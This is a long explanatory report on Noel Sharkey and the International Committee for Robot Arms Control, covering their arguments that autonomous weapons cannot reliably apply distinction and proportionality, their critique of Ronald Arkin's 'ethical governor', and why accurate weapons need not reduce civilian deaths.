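# Noel Sharkey and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control on whether autonomous weapons spare civilians

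## The casualty claim and the founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control

Some roboticists, lawyers and governments hold that weapons able to choose their own targets kill, or will one day kill, fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, rejects this claim, as does the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and experts that he and three colleagues founded in 2009. Sharkey doubts that machines can apply the rules that protect civilians in war, and he and ICRAC also deny that greater accuracy alone would protect anyone.

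### Weapons, loops and legal rules

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in November 2012, and Christof Heyns (2013) used almost the same one in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the United Nations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (the Red Cross from here on, to avoid confusing its initials with ICRAC's) also uses something similar. But in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a summary of governments' views, the UN Secretary-General recorded that states had not agreed on a definition and that several wanted to exclude automatic missile defences.

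By the Pentagon's definition, armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades. The Phalanx gun on warships, for example, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires. The Royal Air Force officer James Beldon (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can interpret a commander's wider intent, and by that definition nobody had built one. Two people can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons already save lives simply because they define the term differently.

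Military writers also sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to firing at it. A human in the loop decides each attack, a human on the loop supervises and can veto an attack the machine has begun, and a human out of the loop takes no part. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman imagined how successive models of one robot, a small armed machine that scouts ahead of infantry in a town, might pass through all three. The first model looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The next starts the attack itself, and the operator can only cancel it. A later model fires on its own and asks permission only when it predicts civilian damage above a set level. Because an enemy can jam or hack the radio link to the operator, designers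 have a continuing reason to do without it.

Most of the argument depends on two rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not fighting. One is the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives on it if it is not. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school, so an attack can break the rule even when the munition hits exactly what it was designed to hit.

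Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Sharkey imagined a strike near a school with 200 children in it. Planning software might choose a bomb that would kill 50 of them over one that would kill them all. Whether the target justifies killing 50 children is a separate question, and the answer depends on the military advantage the commander expects.

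### The case that autonomous weapons would spare civilians

In this report, "the casualty claim" means that autonomous weapons do, or will, kill fewer civilians than the human-controlled alternatives. Its most developed scientific defence came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts with a soldier who cannot tell whether the person in front of him is a threat. The soldier may die if he waits, so he has a reason to shoot early. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can let it hold fire until the threat is confirmed or ruled out, and can accept its loss if the person turns out to be hostile.

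Other advantages follow from what designers can leave out. A robot need not feel fear or anger. Nor need it suffer from what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit under stress of fitting new information to what one already believes. Arkin took this to be part of the reason why the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots to carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. He also thought that a robot working among soldiers might observe and report their abuses, and that its presence alone might deter some. (That last benefit does not depend on the robot's carrying a weapon.)

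For the human side of the comparison Arkin relied on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. In August to October 2006 the Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and for the first time it asked about battlefield ethics. About 10% reported having mistreated noncombatants, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment. On several questions the Army published the two services' answers separately:

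| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

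These numbers are bad, but they don't count casualties. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the military press service's own account, explained that "mistreating" meant stealing from a noncombatant, damaging property without need, or hitting or kicking someone. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported doing so. The survey shows how soldiers feel and some of what they do in anger, but not how many civilians die because of anger and how many because someone misread a video feed or a commander judged their deaths acceptable. Arkin also cited an older study of Vietnam in which a third of the men from moderate combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. That study comes closer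 to measuring killing, though it counts witnesses together with killers.

A survey of soldiers could not show that a machine would do better, and supporters of autonomous weapons have recognized this. Beldon, who wanted such weapons and asked whether they were warfare's best humanitarian hope, observed that Arkin's argument relied much more on the proven failings of humans than on the virtues of machines, which were unproven.

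Arkin's claims were more cautious than the slogan "ethical robots" suggests. In 2010 his list of unsolved problems included giving robots the perception needed to tell combatants from noncombatants. Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that machines could outperform humans in obeying the law, "but not soon and not easily". He was thinking of robots working alongside soldiers on narrow tasks in wars between states. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium on deployment and called a ban premature, but he argued that if robots ever did obey the law better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them.

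In 2013 Arkin and Sharkey agreed that no existing machine was fit for the job. They disagreed about whether research was likely to produce one and whether governments should ban the weapons before finding out.

Anderson and Waxman took up the second question, and their argument does not depend on Arkin's forecast being right. They wrote that a ban trades the risks of autonomous weapons for the real but less visible risk that nobody develops the forms of automation that would have made force more precise and less harmful to people nearby. Autonomy might serve the purposes of the law in some settings but not others, and a treaty that banned it everywhere would also rule out the uses that helped. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they conceded that no one could say how large the gains would be, but held that refusing to look for them would still be morally wrong.

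This is a strong argument against closing off research but a much weaker one for fielding weapons, because the harms are just as unknown. Anderson and Waxman themselves described one such harm. They expected that somebody would soon build and sell a weapon for use in cities that attacks whoever is shooting and ignores the civilians around him, and they noted that such weapons are much easier to make than lawful ones. They proposed that each state legally review every new weapon it develops, and that states gradually work out standards as the technology arrives.

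Governments have made the claim too. In April 2018, the US delegation submitted a working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, to the discussions on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The delegation asserted that "smart" weapons with computers and autonomous functions "have been shown" to reduce the risk to civilians. It described five ways in which this happens or could happen: munitions that disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby, better forecasts of a weapon's effects, automated targeting, and systems that spare troops from having to return fire at once.

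The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer bombs plausibly meant fewer stray bombs. But people had chosen the bridge and the guidance system only had to reach it, so the case is evidence for precise delivery and offers little evidence about machines that choose targets. Some of the paper's other examples do involve autonomous weapons as defined above. A land-based version of Phalanx shoots down rockets and mortar shells, which gives the troops beneath them time to consider a response. The CBU-105 bomb releases submunitions whose sensors find and attack tanks. In both cases the targets are objects with a distinctive signature, and the machine does not have to work out who is a civilian. The American authors changed tense when they turned to artificial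 intelligence, writing that it "could" help commanders notice civilians.

The casualty argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that present systems reduce harm to civilians. This has some support for guided munitions and for defences against rockets and missiles, and anyone can test it against the record of wars. The second is a forecast that future systems could do better than soldiers at deciding whom to attack. Arkin and Beldon made this forecast, and the US delegation supported it largely with examples of present systems. In his introduction to a 2022 reprint of his essay, Beldon admitted that AI had advanced more slowly than he expected towards the judgement he had in mind, but he stood by his conclusion.

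Later statements of the claim have kept both forms. Officials discussing the 2023 US declaration on military AI again put it conditionally, saying that AI "could increase accuracy and precision in the use of force" (quoted in *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Supporters complain that even this conditional claim gets little attention. In *Balancing the lopsided debate*, the legal scholars Jevglevskaja and Liivoja objected that the reports of the CCW's expert group list the risks of autonomy and barely mention its benefits.

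The blogger benvanroo makes a more confident version of the claim in the recent *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*. He compares American wars from Korea to Afghanistan and finds that the civilian share of deaths broadly fell as weapons and intelligence improved, though he grants that the trend is uneven and that he has not controlled for other causes. He argues that bombs now land within metres of where their users aim them, so the remaining problem is the intelligence used to choose targets, which AI can improve. He is writing about AI in targeting generally, including software that proposes targets for humans to approve, which is not an autonomous weapon. But like Sharkey, he locates the problem in the choice of target.

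The policy dispute was still open in 2026. When the CCW's experts met in Geneva that March, several states pressed for a binding requirement of human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. The United States would not accept fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

### Sharkey and the founding of ICRAC

Sharkey worked in AI and explained it to the public before he turned to military robots in about 2007. He held a fellowship for media work from a British research council between 2004 and 2010, and at Sheffield he was professor of both robotics and public engagement. In 2006 he and Amanda Sharkey published a paper on how readily people attribute minds to moving objects. He later found the same weakness in how officers and engineers talked about military robots. In 2008 he published two papers, one of them on whether autonomous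 weapons could distinguish combatants from civilians, and by 2012 he had a research fellowship to assess battlefield robots on ethical and technical grounds.

By then, the published roadmaps of all the US forces included plans for autonomous weapons, which governments were not discussing with one another. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that four academics who had been reading each other's papers found they were all worried about this. They met in Sheffield in September 2009, with one joining electronically, and founded ICRAC. *New Scientist* described them as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher in a report that ICRAC reproduces on its website.

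Of the four, Sharkey had the expertise to say what sensors and software could do. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, worked on arms control, studying which treaties covered uncrewed weapons, where the gaps were, and what limits states might agree to. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, pressed the moral question of whether a machine should ever decide to kill. Robert Sparrow worked at a bioethics centre at Monash University in Melbourne and had written on the ethics of designing military robots. Sharkey cited him on who is responsible for a robot's mistakes. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow later judged part of the critics' moral case weaker than they had claimed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition.

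In ICRAC's short *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called on the international community to begin discussing arms control for military robots and proposed five subjects. The first was the danger that such weapons would lower the threshold of armed conflict. The second was a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, for which they gave one reason, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The others were limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

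A year later, in the autumn of 2010, ICRAC held a larger workshop in Berlin, which produced a longer and much firmer text. The signatories went beyond the founders' call for a discussion and said what a treaty should contain. It would prohibit autonomous weapons and limit the numbers, endurance and minimum size of remotely controlled ones, as well as their range and payload. They extended the principle about killing to any decision to injure a person or to start a battle or war, and required that at least one person be responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. They also allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary or where there was a compelling case for it to protect people from immediate threats. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles might well qualify, so these exceptions could cover some of the best examples in the American paper of 2018.

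The workshop adopted it by majority vote, and 21 participants signed it, including the four founders. ICRAC's published version records that others disagreed, both about details and about "the underlying questions of ethics, policy, and political strategy", and that some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for.

Neither text rests on a finding that machines are inaccurate. The Berlin signatories did warn that autonomous systems "may further the indiscriminate and disproportionate use of force", but this was one of several dangers they listed, and they offered no technical evidence for it. Their main grounds were the pace of war, the stability of relations between states, and human responsibility. They judged that the long-term risks outweighed any apparent short-term benefits, and they welcomed any loss of combat effectiveness that their principle would impose on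 armed robots. Evidence of a very accurate robot would not have answered most of these objections. Neither text alone refutes the casualty claim either, since one can fully accept the founders' principle and still believe that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

The technical case against the claim came mainly from Sharkey's papers and later ICRAC statements. Governments heard it in May 2014, when delegates from 87 countries gathered in Geneva for the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons. According to Sharkey's *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014), he debated Arkin there on the technical obstacles to building a weapon that could comply with the law, and urged the delegates to think about human control instead of machine autonomy.

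## Why Sharkey held that machines cannot apply the rules that protect civilians

The technical case Sharkey took to Geneva in 2014 was about six years old. In *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), he asked for international discussion and legislation on autonomous robots "before it is too late". He set out his main arguments in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* in early 2009. He reused much of that article in *Killing Made Easy*, a book chapter he finished in 2010 or later. His 2012 paper reduced part of the argument to a list. The last version from these years is *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), which he wrote with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University.

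### Telling civilians from combatants

In 2012 Sharkey listed three things that the rule of distinction requires and robots lacked: adequate sensing, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write down, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. All three were already in the 2009 article, though not as a list.

In 2009 Sharkey wrote that the cameras, sonar, lasers, and infrared and temperature sensors a robot could then carry might show that something was human, but little else. Laboratory systems could recognize faces or read expressions, but not in real time on people who were moving about. He doubted that they would help much in the confusion of battle, since British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. By 2012 he conceded that armies might eventually use face recognition to target particular individuals in limited circumstances.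 He also pointed out that a robot would have to recognize soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, because the law protects them too.

Sharkey's example of the best that sensors could do was the BLU-108, the submunition inside the CBU-105 bomb that the American delegation later cited as a humanitarian example. It parachutes towards the ground and releases four warheads, which use an infrared sensor to find hot objects and a laser to check their profile. This works over a column of tanks, but Sharkey wrote that over a town the same warheads would destroy buses, cars and lorries. He predicted in 2009 that robot weapons of the next 25 years would at best be like this, able to sense a target but not to tell whether it was innocent. They would also lack one of the submunition's safeguards, its maximum reach of 820 feet.

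The missing definition is a programming problem. A computer can carry out any procedure that can be written in a programming language, but the programmer has to spell out every step. The instruction "If civilian, do not shoot" works only if the programmer can also specify what a civilian is. Sharkey found no such specification in the law. He read the 1949 Geneva Convention as relying on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone outside several categories of combatant.

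This step is weaker than it looks. A program that could recognize every kind of combatant could easily be coded to treat everyone else as a civilian. But the categories depend on facts such as membership of an armed force, which a camera often cannot detect. A programmer also doesn't always need a definition, because a machine-learning system can learn a category from labelled examples, though someone who knows which people were civilians still has to label them. Sharkey also quoted, without discussing it, the Protocol's rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. That rule somewhat supports Arkin's position, because a robot that need not defend itself can hold fire whenever its confidence is low. But its confidence scores would have to be reliable, and in 2009 nobody had shown that they would be.

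Sharkey thought the most serious thing machines lacked was common sense. He wrote in 2009 that knowing whom to shoot among insurgents requires awareness of the situation and a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people intend and will probably do next. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A detector that classified such a child as "person with rifle" would be correct, but a soldier who understood the scene would not fire. Sharkey offered these as cases where lethal force is inappropriate, which is a wider class than unlawful attacks, since fighters at a funeral may still be lawful targets. The Harpy similarly cannot tell whether a radar stands on a school roof, and a better radar receiver would not help. Sharkey and Suchman added that the munition depends on the accuracy of its database of friendly signals.

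J. S. Canning, a US naval engineer, had hoped to avoid these problems by letting machines target only other machines and leaving people to target people. Sharkey replied in *Killing Made Easy* that you can seldom hit a weapon without hitting the person using it, and that a robot might not be able to tell a weapon from something harmless. He imagined a little girl being "blown away" because she had pointed her ice cream at a robot to offer it some.

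Sharkey conceded that if all combatants wore the same clearly marked uniforms, or better still radio tags, the problem might not be very different from that of conventional bombing. He thought this hardly mattered, since the whole point of robot weapons was to fight insurgents. But Arkin was thinking of wars between states, where uniforms are normal, and not of current counterinsurgency, so the two men were closer than their public debate suggests. Even in wars between states, it is difficult to recognize soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and Arkin listed this among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve.

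### The easy and the hard problem of proportionality

In 2012, Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a munition to minimize incidental harm, and the US military already had software for this called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. In his school example, finding the bomb that kills 50 children instead of 200 solves only the easy problem.

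One should be fair to the software, however. If the commander would have attacked in any case, 150 children are alive because of it, and this is just the sort of saving that defenders of the casualty claim have in mind. Sharkey's example shows that software can save lives without making an attack lawful. It doesn't show that the software saves no lives. (He was also unsure how much bugsplat had achieved in practice.)

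In 2009 Sharkey explained why he thought nobody could program a machine to solve the hard problem. The law forbids harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage", and he objected that this phrase "is not a specification". It gives no unit for comparing a dead insurgent with dead children. The military advantage is also hard to estimate. Estimating it means comparing what is likely to happen after the attack with what would have happened without it, and the attack may deter an enemy or disrupt his organization as well as destroy something. In 2012 he added that a strike may set back its own purpose by upsetting the local population.

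The commander may also be wrong about who is there, so any calculation would have to multiply the value of the target by the probability that it is present. Sharkey took a case from the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which CIA drone operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, reportedly local men collecting scrap metal. He also cited Operation Phoenix, the American assassination programme in Vietnam, where South Vietnamese officials had put people on the list to erase gambling debts or settle family quarrels. Humans were responsible for both failures, so they count against autonomous weapons only to the extent that a machine would receive the same bad information and be less likely to notice.

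Sharkey admitted that commanders cannot calculate proportionality either. They make such decisions almost daily, "despite the impossibility of proportionality calculations", using a subjective standard. If there is no correct answer to compute, there is no agreed measure by which soldiers do better than machines, and a program that imitated experienced commanders well might do about as well as they do. The remaining objection would be about who ought to decide. In 2012 Sharkey wanted "responsible, accountable human commanders" to do it, and a program is not accountable to anyone, even if it imitates a commander well.

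### What Arkin's ethical governor did

Anderson and Waxman had cited Arkin's work as an ambitious attempt to capture distinction and proportionality in algorithms. Sharkey replied in 2012 that Arkin was researching neither, and had only suggested that machines would solve them one day.

Its main part was the "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, described it as a "bolt-on component" between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor takes in the proposal, data about the target and its surroundings, and details of the mission such as the boundaries of the permitted "kill zone". It then works through these steps:

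1. It turns the data into simple logical statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone or near a medical facility.
2. It compares the statements with a stored list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the shot.
3. It checks whether the rules of engagement positively require an attack. If they do not, it blocks the shot.
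4. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for the combination that is most likely to destroy the target with the least incidental damage. If the damage would still be too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the shot.

In one simulated mission, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds enemy troops attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the governor's list forbids attacks near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one. The case closely resembles Sharkey's example of insurgents burying their dead, and the program produced the result he would have wanted. But it did so because of where the troops were, and the landmark rule would not have stopped an attack on the same men if they had been burying a comrade in an open field.

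Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system" because it relied entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. It had no sensors and could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. The published design supports his description. The program first tests whether the target is "sufficiently discriminated", but Arkin and colleagues wrote that they had assumed accurate discrimination, which was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The program also runs only while military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility, and it takes the degree of necessity as given. People or other software therefore had to identify the target and decide how important it was to destroy it before the governor ran. On proportionality, the governor itself handled only what Sharkey called the easy problem.

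Sharkey overstated his case when he wrote that the prototype had "no inference engine". It included an interpreter that drew logical conclusions from its list of statements and constraints. But it could not do the common-sense reasoning he had in mind, such as concluding from the behaviour of a group of men that they are mourning.

### The guilt rule and the thermostat

A companion program, the "ethical adaptor", ran after the robot fired. It kept a number that Arkin called guilt, which rose when an operator criticized what the robot had done, or when the damage, as the robot assessed it, exceeded the software's prediction by more than a set margin. The number could not fall during a mission. As it passed successive thresholds, the adaptor switched off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, and above a maximum it switched off all of them. The robot could still scout, and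 an operator could override the rule by explicitly taking responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues published a short run with invented numbers, purely as an illustration. A robot helicopter drops a guided bomb, having predicted no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two of them and badly damages a civilian building. Each death counts for 1 point, the error about casualties for 50 and the error about the building for 25. Because the mission is of medium importance, the program multiplies the total by 0.75:

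0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is enough to disable the guided bombs but below the maximum of 100, so the helicopter flies on and attacks a second target with missiles. More civilians die than the software predicted, the total reaches the maximum, and the software disables every weapon. The researchers gave no arithmetic for this second strike. If, again only for illustration, it did exactly the same harm as the first, the total would be 115.5. If it killed two people and damaged no buildings, it would add 39, bringing the total to 96.75, and the robot could still fire any weapon with a higher cut-off.

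On a mission of high importance the multiplier is 0.5, so the same first strike adds only 38.5 to the variable. The robot's self-assessment counts only damage beyond the forecast, so a strike that killed exactly as many civilians as the software had predicted would add nothing, however many that was, unless an operator complained.

Sharkey objected above all to calling the variable "guilt". Guilt, he wrote, requires at least that one is aware of one's obligations and can bear responsibility for one's actions. Arkin's variable was a number with a cut-off, as in a thermostat that turns off the heat at a certain temperature. Sharkey took the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, a professor of AI at Yale, who had warned that researchers who label a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, above all themselves. McDermott proposed giving it a name like "G0034" and seeing whether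 anyone was still convinced. Sharkey suggested renaming the guilt variable "weapons disabler". Arkin's laboratory, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, used similar language on its project page *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, which described the work as generating "an artificial conscience". Sharkey also wrote that the machine relied on human input to register violations. In the published run, troops on the ground reported the deaths, but the robot detected the damaged building itself.

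Sharkey developed the thermostat comparison into a story. The owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating, and elderly residents suffer hypothermia. The law then forces him to install a thermostat with a fixed, safe setting. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision. Sharkey wanted the military to think about robots this way and quoted a July 2012 Pentagon advisory report that warned that treating machines as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement".

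If a weapons disabler reliably stopped a robot that had begun to kill civilians, those civilians would be safer whatever its programmers called the device. Sharkey acknowledged in *Killing Made Easy* that the real value of Arkin's project would be to add safety constraints that helped "to cut down the number of civilian casualties". His complaint about language therefore doesn't refute the claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. It does count against one way of reaching that claim, in which a general or a legislator hears that robots have guilt and compassion and supposes that they must have judgement too.

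Arkin and colleagues addressed part of the complaint by writing in a note that "guilt" referred only to the variable and did not imply that the robot felt anything. But they kept the word "compassion" and argued that a robot that strictly obeyed the laws of war exhibited it, because lawmakers had already put a good deal of compassion into those laws. Sharkey compared this to calling his refrigerator compassionate because it had never stopped his children from taking food.

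Arkin made modest claims for the software from the start. In the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier (2008) reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In 2013 he described it as "baby-steps", denied that it was a "fieldable solution", and said that others might find far better approaches. He and his colleagues argued that the adaptor was better than no such mechanism, because errors could only make the robot less destructive. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought he was offering a finished product, but he also conceded Sharkey's main point about the governor, that somebody else had to supply the perception.

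Arkin thought that somebody would build robots that behaved better than soldiers. He saw "no fundamental scientific barriers" to doing so, and he held that the robots would not need the full moral faculties of a human being. He added that saying a thing cannot be built does not make it true, or there would be no submarines or space stations. Those examples show that some sceptics about technology have been wrong, but they give no particular reason to think that Sharkey was one of them.

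### Which steps claim that it is impossible

Most of what Sharkey wrote about distinction described the technology of the time. When he stated in 2009 that no sensing system could make the distinction, he was describing existing machines, and his 25-year forecast was an expert's guess. In 2012 he wrote more precisely that limited discrimination might come "in certain narrowly constrained circumstances within the next fifty years", but he suspected that discrimination at a human level "may be computationally intractable". In a footnote he added that, as a scientist, he could not rule out a "black swan event", an unforeseen advance that would change his mind. The following year Sharkey and Suchman repeated the fifty-year estimate and again said only that human-level discrimination "may" be intractable.

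Sharkey's only claim of impossibility here is that the problem is intractable, meaning that the computing it requires grows beyond what any practical machine could supply. He offered no proof of this. Soldiers distinguish fighters from civilians, imperfectly, with brains of a fixed size and often in seconds. This suggests that doing the job about as well as they do is not intractable, though it doesn't show how to build a machine that could.

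Sharkey held more firmly to his claim about proportionality than to his claim about discrimination. After a series of expert meetings in 2014, he accepted in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* that machine discrimination "will gradually improve over time", though not enough for the foreseeable future. He made no similar allowance for proportionality, because weighing an attack against its military advantage "is not a quantitative measure". Better cameras could not refute that claim, but someone might still dispute it by showing that software can reproduce the judgements of good commanders. The argument would then return to accountability.

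Sharkey's hedges matter most for what governments should do. In 2009 he asked them to restrict or ban the deployment of these weapons until they had discussed how a robot might pass an "innocents discrimination test". That demand fits his evidence well, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to field the weapon. By 2012 he wanted a total ban on developing autonomous lethal targeting. A lack of evidence supports this less well, because a ban on development would also prevent much of the testing that could supply the evidence. Civilian work on computer vision might still produce the advance he could not rule out, but nobody could build it into a weapon to test whether it spared civilians. To justify a ban on development, he needed reasons that would hold even if the machines became accurate.

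## Why Sharkey and ICRAC say accurate weapons need not protect civilians

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Sharkey drew such reasons from the American use of drones. The article concerns the plans to automate killing that had been prominent in most US forces' roadmaps since 2004. The planners wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and then out of it. Sharkey accepted that this might bring considerable military advantages. He repeated his worries about distinction and proportionality, then added two that would remain even if the sensors worked. He argued that security and intelligence forces could misuse automated weapons to extend the range of legally questionable targeted killings, as they had already done with drones, and that autonomous robots would worsen the "alleged moral disengagement" of remote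 pilots.

### What drones made easier

In 2002 the CIA carried out its first drone strike in Yemen, with a missile from an armed Predator. By about 2010, as Sharkey wrote in *Killing Made Easy*, the agency in effect had its own air force over Somalia, Yemen, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Predators had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007 and passed a million in 2010. (Those hours include surveillance, so they show how available the weapon had become, but not how often anyone fired it.)

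In October 2009 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked the United States how the CIA was accountable for the people it targeted. The government declined to answer because the operations were covert. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, later insisted that the strikes complied with all applicable law. Sharkey objected that nobody outside the government could check this. Outsiders did not know what evidence was enough to condemn someone, and the condemned person could not appeal or surrender. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, because it only makes a missile more likely to kill the person the agency chose.

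Legal review of new weapons, the safeguard that Anderson and Waxman favoured, had also done little to slow the process. Military lawyers first cleared the Predator for surveillance. When the Air Force armed it with Hellfire missiles, the lawyers reasoned that they had already approved both the drone and the missile, so the combination needed no new approval. Sharkey pointed out that an army could use the same reasoning to put an approved gun on an approved autonomous robot.

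Sharkey relied on reports in the Pakistani press that drone attacks had killed 14 al-Qaeda leaders and perhaps more than 600 civilians. He warned that no one knew the true civilian toll. If the reports were right, about 43 civilians died for every leader, but that ratio leaves out every fighter of lower rank. The figures also don't show what would have happened without drones. A ground offensive or heavier bombing might have killed more civilians, but with no attack at all, those 600 people would not have been killed. Sharkey's argument holds only if many of the drone strikes would not have been replaced by another kind of attack. That is plausible for covert attacks in countries where the United States was not openly at war, though he did not show it.

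An obvious objection to using this record against autonomous weapons is that the drones had human operators, so if the record is bad, it counts against human control. Sharkey himself wrote that having a man in the loop made "very little difference to the collaterally damaged villagers in Waziristan", and Arkin could have quoted that to support his own position.

One reply is that the human control was often poor. Sharkey noted that some operators had very little time to decide whether to veto an attack. In a statement he read to the CCW's experts in Geneva, ICRAC (2017) complained of "token efforts" to say that a human was somewhere in or on the loop, and asked why no delegate had mentioned 30 years of research on how people supervise computers. ICRAC was asking for more than a human presence. But this reply requires ICRAC to describe the kind of control that protects civilians and show that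 it does so. The drone record shows at most that a weaker kind does not.

A better reply is that autonomous weapons could increase the number of attacks. Remotely piloted aircraft need pilots and many support staff, and in late 2008 the US Air Force's budget gained $412 million to train more drone pilots. One person cannot steer several robots at once, and the armed forces wanted autonomy partly so that a single soldier could start a large attack from the ground and the air. If drones led to more strikes because they were cheap and put no pilot in danger, autonomous weapons would remove one of the remaining limits, the need for so many operators.

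Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a year and each kills two civilians on average, so 200 civilians die. It then adopts a more precise weapon that kills one civilian per strike on average. Because the weapon is easy to use, commanders order 300 strikes, and 300 civilians die. Deaths from strikes would have fallen only if commanders had ordered fewer than 200. However, if the extra 200 strikes replaced shelling that would have killed more than 100 civilians, the new weapon would still have saved lives overall.

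So autonomous weapons can spare civilians in each strike without sparing them over the whole war, and people who defend the casualty claim usually have the single strike in mind. Evidence that civilians' share of deaths has fallen since the Korean War doesn't settle this either, because the number of civilian deaths can rise while their share falls. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011), Sharkey blamed an "illusion of accuracy" for the spread of the battle space into places where many civilians were dying. He also expected governments to start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers died, which had been the first concern in ICRAC's mission statement.

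### Distance and the reluctance to kill

In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey based his worry about disengagement on an old theory that fear of being killed and resistance to killing hold soldiers back, and that distance weakens both. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who interviewed American infantry during the Second World War, claimed that only 15 to 20% of riflemen were able or willing to fire. Sharkey acknowledged that other historians have sharply criticized Marshall's methods, but thought that other battles supported the general finding. At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them. At Gettysburg, 90% of the 27,574 muskets retrieved from the battlefield were still loaded.

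This is suggestive at best, because frightened men also shoot badly, and a soldier killed before he can fire leaves a loaded musket behind.

Arkin expected a machine without fear to protect civilians by holding fire in doubtful cases where a soldier would shoot. Sharkey observed that distance removes a soldier's reluctance to shoot along with his fear, and some of that reluctance also protects civilians. Both effects could be real, and neither man measured which is larger.

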